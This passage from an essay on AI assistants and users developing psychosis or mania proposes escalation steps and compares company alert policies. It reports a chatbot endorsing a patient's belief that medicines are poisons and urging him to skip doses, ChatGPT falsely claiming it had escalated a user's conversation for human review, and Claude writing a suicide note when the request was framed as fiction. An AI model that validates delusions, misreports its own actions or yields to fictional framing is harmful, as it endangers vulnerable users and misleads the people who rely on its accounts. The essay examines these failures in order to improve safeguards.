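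The real gain would be far smaller, because these changes often occur together for ordinary reasons. A student with exams next week may study with an assistant until dawn, and someone starting a novel may work just as late and begin writing about conspiracies. Au Yeung and colleagues list increasing use that displaces sleep, work and relationships among the patterns in reported cases, but say that nobody has validated the list. Researchers would need to test any combination of changes on the conversations of people whose later health they know, including many who stayed well.

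Looking for change also requires a record of what is normal for each user. A new account has no such record, and someone who uses three assistants leaves only part of one with each company. Keeping months of data on everyone's sleep and interests would raise the privacy objections to monitoring adults.

This method would probably work best for illnesses that start quickly. If someone becomes manic over ten days, their hours of use and topics may be completely different from the previous month's. But if a person withdraws and gradually becomes more suspicious over 18 months, each week will look much like the one before. A system that kept updating its baseline for normal use could count these gradual changes as normal and never raise an alarm. People whose psychosis develops slowly also tend to wait longest for treatment, so the method could miss many of the people whose treatment is most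 delayed.

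## What an assistant should do when a young heavy user shows signs of illness

The case report by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describes a 19-year-old heavy user who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. A first-episode programme prescribed an antipsychotic, but after six weeks he had improved little, and his parents said he was becoming secretive.

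A peer-support worker who got on well with the patient discovered a likely reason. The patient was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called "Noah" and described as "the only person that understands me". When he raised concerns about his medicine, the chatbot agreed with his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

The clinicians asked about his relationship with the chatbot rather than debating whether it was right, and told him they were worried that its advice had put his health at risk. In four weekly sessions, they explained that chatbots are language models that tend to agree with people. He and the team then wrote a plan for him to delete his chat history, switch off memory, use the chatbot only for short supervised tasks, and get most of his support from an in-person group for people with social anxiety. He also accepted a monthly injection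 in place of daily tablets, so that he no longer had to decide every day whether to take his medicine.

Over about three months, his delusions weakened, and he used the chatbot less and went to more group meetings. The injections may explain most of the improvement, since his stability closely followed how consistently he took them. The team made all the changes at once for a single patient, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that they worked from general principles.

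An assistant can avoid arguing, name a specific danger, stop carrying the story from one chat to the next, and direct the user towards other people, though it can't give injections or supervise anyone. It should never encourage someone to skip prescribed medicine, and should refer anyone with doubts about their medicine to the prescriber.

### A proposed sequence of steps

Suppose a 20-year-old starts a spy game with an assistant, which plays his handler. By the third night, he no longer treats it as a game. He writes from midnight until six, though a week earlier he used the assistant for only half an hour a day. He says that song lyrics contain his orders and that he will soon learn the target of his secret mission.

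The table proposes what the assistant could do, from the mildest step to the most serious. Nobody has tested the sequence as a whole.

| Step | Sign that warrants it | Harm of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Change of tone | He states an implausible belief as fact | The assistant is less fun to talk to |
| Question about sleep | He writes through the night or has unusual energy | A few seconds, and perhaps a feeling of being watched |
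| End to role-play | The story starts to affect his real life | A writer or player loses a scene |
| Fresh conversation | The assistant has agreed with the belief, or the theme has lasted for several nights | He loses useful context |
| Named early-psychosis service | The belief lasts for days while he sleeps badly, withdraws or stops coping | Worry, stigma and a wasted appointment |
| Trusted person | He is getting worse or will not contact a service | Embarrassment, or lost privacy if the company makes contact |
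| Emergency line | He may hurt himself or someone else, is not eating or drinking, or is severely confused | Fear, and possibly an unwanted police visit |

Immediate danger overrides this order. If he writes, even on the first night, that he is about to attack his target, the assistant should go straight to the emergency line.

Changing the assistant's tone has the most direct evidence behind it. *AI Psychosis* found that this reduced the escalation of delusional language, though only with simulated users. In *An update on our mental health work*, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) say that Google has trained Gemini to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact". In this case, the assistant could say that hearing orders in songs must be unsettling, but that it doesn't believe the songs contain any.

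A gentle tone isn't enough if the assistant misses the danger in what the user plans to do. Aquilina and colleagues give an example in which Llama-3.1-8B recognised self-harm as a risk in an ordinary distressed conversation, but validated the same behaviour as meaningful when the user described it in delusional terms. If a user believes he has a mission, the assistant should therefore ask what it requires him to do, even if he seems calm and happy.

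Asking about sleep has only indirect support, from research linking lost sleep to psychosis and mania. The assistant should ask for a number, such as how many hours the user slept on each of the last three nights, because someone becoming manic may sincerely say he is sleeping fine. It shouldn't treat a reassuring number as ruling out illness. The Danish man who believed he belonged to a secret resistance movement was sleeping about eight hours a night, according to his watch.

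Role-play can weaken other safeguards. In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), testers found that Claude would write a realistic suicide note when they framed the request as fiction. In the spy game, the assistant should drop the handler's voice and say plainly that it was playing a character and there is no mission. The user may take this as part of the plot, so denying it repeatedly would probably achieve little. If it isn't clear whether he believes the story, the assistant can ask him first.

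The evidence is mixed on whether starting a new conversation makes an assistant safer. Moore and colleagues found that longer conversation histories made several harmful behaviours more common, but the safest models tested by Nicholls and colleagues became more careful as the history grew. A new chat can also leave the assistant unaware of earlier warning signs. Common Sense Media found that testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts could open a new chat with Claude and get details about harmful substances that it had just refused to give.

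OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial solution to this problem: "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one chat to another for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, the updates that included these notes improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes don't cover psychosis or mania, but a similar one could record that the user has barely slept for three nights and believes he has a mission. The new chat would then start with the warning but without the handler, the lyrics or the earlier replies that encouraged him.

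Such notes can be wrong. OpenAI's notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note about psychosis could lead the assistant to spend weeks treating a novelist as mentally ill. The notes should expire quickly, and users should be able to correct them. The assistant should also leave the old conversation in the user's account, because a doctor may need to read it.

Naming an early-psychosis service is more useful than advising someone to "seek professional help" because it gives them somewhere to call, as the Norwegian campaign did. The assistant could give the local service's phone number, say whether it accepts self-referrals, and offer to draft the first message. It should suggest an assessment of the user's sleep and recent experiences without telling him that he is psychotic. Even at high-risk clinics, most patients do not develop psychosis within three years, and a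 popular assistant could easily overwhelm a small clinic by referring healthy people.

Before any company contacts a trusted person, the assistant should encourage the user to reach out himself. It could help him write, "I've hardly slept since Monday and I'm scared. Can you come over?" It should ask whom he trusts and not assume it's a parent. The 19-year-old opened up to a peer-support worker, although his parents were closely involved in his care.

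An assistant should treat more than suicidal language as an emergency. Someone who refuses water to protect secret messages is in danger even if he wants to live. Common Sense Media praised Claude's response to a tester who described serious psychosis and refused help. Claude named the problem, said it would not keep engaging, and displayed buttons for calling or texting 988, the US crisis line. But refusing to continue seems risky, because at four in the morning the user may have nobody else to talk to. It would be better to keep replying, but only about getting him safely to another person.

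### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

OpenAI began rolling out an alert system for adults on 7 May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user nominates one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If software detects that the user may be discussing self-harm in a seriously worrying way, ChatGPT warns the user that the company may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the user's chat with ChatGPT, which OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour.

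If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, without quotations or a transcript. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the contact to listen, ask directly about suicide, and call emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger. It gives no advice on talking to someone with a delusion.

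The feature doesn't cover psychosis or mania. The launch announcement referred to self-harm, and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* now describes the trigger as talk of suicide. The 20-year-old could write about his mission for a week without triggering an alert. According to the help page, the feature is also unavailable in shared workspaces, including ChatGPT Edu, so a student who uses only a university account can't use it.

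Many people may not know that ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature exists. A producer for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app, and it acknowledged the feature only after a reporter insisted. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice chats, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

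Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Offering it early matters even more for psychosis, because someone who already believes he is on a secret mission may see the invitation as an attempt to expose him.

OpenAI could extend the feature to psychosis and mania, as a separate choice when users enrol. It would have to reconsider the warning it gives users before each alert. Warning them first is honest and lets them reach out to their contact themselves, but a frightened user might respond by removing the contact. Users could decide in advance, while well, whether a removal should take effect immediately or after two days.

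### What other companies do

Anthropic relies more on the user to seek help. Its *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a banner that offers local helplines and a safety plan that takes about five minutes to write. Separate detection software triggers the banner, the user can dismiss it, and Anthropic doesn't send conversations to the helplines. Under its protocol for suicide and self-harm, Anthropic also shows the banner for fiction that centres on those themes. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, because a novelist can dismiss an unnecessary banner with one click.

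Gemini shows a "Help is available" panel when a conversation concerns mental health. When it detects possible suicide or self-harm, it shows a one-touch connection to a hotline that stays visible for the rest of the conversation. It doesn't yet alert parents, but Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) report in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* that Google appears to be building such alerts.

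Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) says that staff review every chat its software flags and alert a supervising parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The company is also building a way to contact emergency services about adults and teenagers at imminent risk of suicide. It already makes such referrals for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 in the previous year, but it doesn't say what happened to the people referred.

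These systems are designed mainly for suicide and self-harm. None of the companies describes a way to connect a user with an early-psychosis service.

### ChatGPT's false claims of escalation

When Allan Brooks told ChatGPT to report their conversation to OpenAI, it repeatedly and falsely claimed to have done so. Adler found that ChatGPT claimed to have flagged the conversation manually and said that Brooks's distress had also triggered an automatic flag. Hours later, it told Brooks the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

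OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether other software had flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team himself. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and the next gave general advice about AI errors.

Brooks was sceptical enough to keep checking, but someone in greater danger might wait for help that isn't coming. Adler also mentions a distressed man who believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, and who later provoked police into killing him.

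In NPR's test, ChatGPT made the opposite mistake and denied having a feature that existed. The remedy for both errors, which Adler recommends, is to give the model an up-to-date list of the product's features and regularly test whether it describes them correctly.

It would now be false for an assistant to promise either complete secrecy or rescue. ChatGPT could accurately say, "I can't contact anyone for you. OpenAI's systems may flag some conversations for staff to read, but I can't see whether that has happened. If you need help tonight, you or someone with you has to call." This may disturb a user who already fears surveillance, but discovering later that the assistant had lied would give him much more reason to distrust it.

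### Alerts to families and calls to the police

An alert can warn a family that would otherwise learn nothing until a crisis. But signs of psychosis are easy to misread, and even the good detector assumed earlier would flag about 13 young people wrongly for each one it flagged correctly. Human reviewers could catch many of these errors, but they would have to read private conversations, mostly from people who are not having a first episode.

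Some users already object to this. Al-Sibai described people as "incensed" in 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that it might report threats to the police. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action in which two users allege that outside contractors read conversations without consent. Neither source shows how many people would stop confiding in an assistant. But an alert may leave the 20-year-old worse off if he then closes his account and moves to an open model with no safeguards.

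Alerting a user's family may also be unsafe, because a parent may be violent or may be the subject of the delusion. Letting the user choose a contact in advance avoids much of this danger, though a partner who seemed trustworthy at enrolment may not be a year later. Meta's policy of alerting parents when in doubt is easier to defend for suicide risk in a supervised teenager than for strange ideas in an adult, because strange ideas are common among people who stay well.

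Where there is no early-psychosis service, an alert may frighten a family without telling them where to get help. The alert should therefore name the best available alternative, such as a family doctor or the nearest hospital with a psychiatrist, and explain which signs need urgent care. If the message is only "please check in", a relative who may never have seen psychosis before would have to work out most of what to do alone.

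Police visits carry greater risks. A user with delusions about surveillance could take officers at the door as proof, and he would be partly right, because a company had read his messages and reported him. A frightened person may run or fight. Like an involuntary admission, a police visit could also put him off treatment.

Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, from a plaintiffs' law firm, reports that OpenAI warned that unannounced officers could cause "distress" to a young person. The piece concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died. About a dozen employees had reviewed the shooter's account months earlier, and some wanted to contact the police, but the company only banned the account. OpenAI has since told the Canadian government that it would refer the same account to the police under its new rules.

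The case strongly supports calling the police about a credible threat to others, but not about psychosis alone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets the threshold at an "imminent and credible risk" to other people, though the user need not state a target, method and time. A report summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* similarly recommends human-reviewed referrals for credible, specific and imminent threats. It also names the 988 line as a possible route for people in crisis and would require companies to publish their escalation policies.

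Too little has been published to judge these referrals. OpenAI made more than 200 between July and September 2026 but did not say how many led to arrests or were mistaken, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). In one case, Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days over alleged plans to kill his son and attack police. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a great deal if a chatbot had encouraged a delusion, so a company that makes a referral should preserve both sides of the conversation.

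*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two reports that Anthropic made to police within about six weeks. One user said he had been joking about killing the company's chief executive. The other, a woman in Florida who had written about shooting up a sheriff's office, said she used Claude as a diary. She now faces a felony charge. These cases show how much a reviewer has to infer from text, though staff can't safely assume that such messages are harmless. Brinsa could find no published threshold for when Anthropic reports a user to police.

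### The same signs at 16, 20 and 40

The three policies differ mainly in what the company does outside the conversation. The table separates the two versions of the policy that treats all adults alike.

| Policy | At 16 | At 20 | At 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special protections end at 18 | Alert a linked parent to severe signs | Leave further contact to the user or a contact he has chosen | Same as at 20 |
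| Protections continue to the mid-twenties | Alert a linked parent to severe signs | Start with night-time prompts and memory limits on, and an earlier invitation to name a contact | Offer the same features, switched off by default |
| Same safeguards for every adult, responsive version | Use the separate rules for minors | Look for several signs together and alert a chosen contact if they are severe | Same as at 20 |
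| Same safeguards for every adult, privacy-first version | Use the separate rules for minors | Reply carefully and let the user make any contact | Same as at 20 |

None of these policies gives a good reason for the user's age to change the assistant's tone, its question about sleep or its refusal to play the handler. Age also seems a weak reason to suggest a clinic sooner at 20 than at 40, as a supporter of the youth setting might want. In the pooled data on high-risk patients, most of whom were in their teens and early twenties, age added almost nothing to what clinicians knew from the symptoms, and a few nights without sleep are alarming at any age.

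If the user is 16, the assistant should ask which adult at home or school they feel safe with. The company should also be able to alert a linked parent to signs of severe psychosis or mania, which are not among the listed reasons for ChatGPT's current parental alerts. If the teenager says that the parent is violent, a reviewer should look for another route, such as a child protection service, before sending any alert.

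The right clinic also depends on age. In Australia, a 20-year-old could go to a headspace centre, but a 40-year-old would need a family doctor or an adult mental health service. In England, an early-intervention team could see either. The 40-year-old is also more likely to have been ill before, so the assistant should ask whether they have a psychiatrist or a crisis plan, and whether they have recently stopped taking any medicine.
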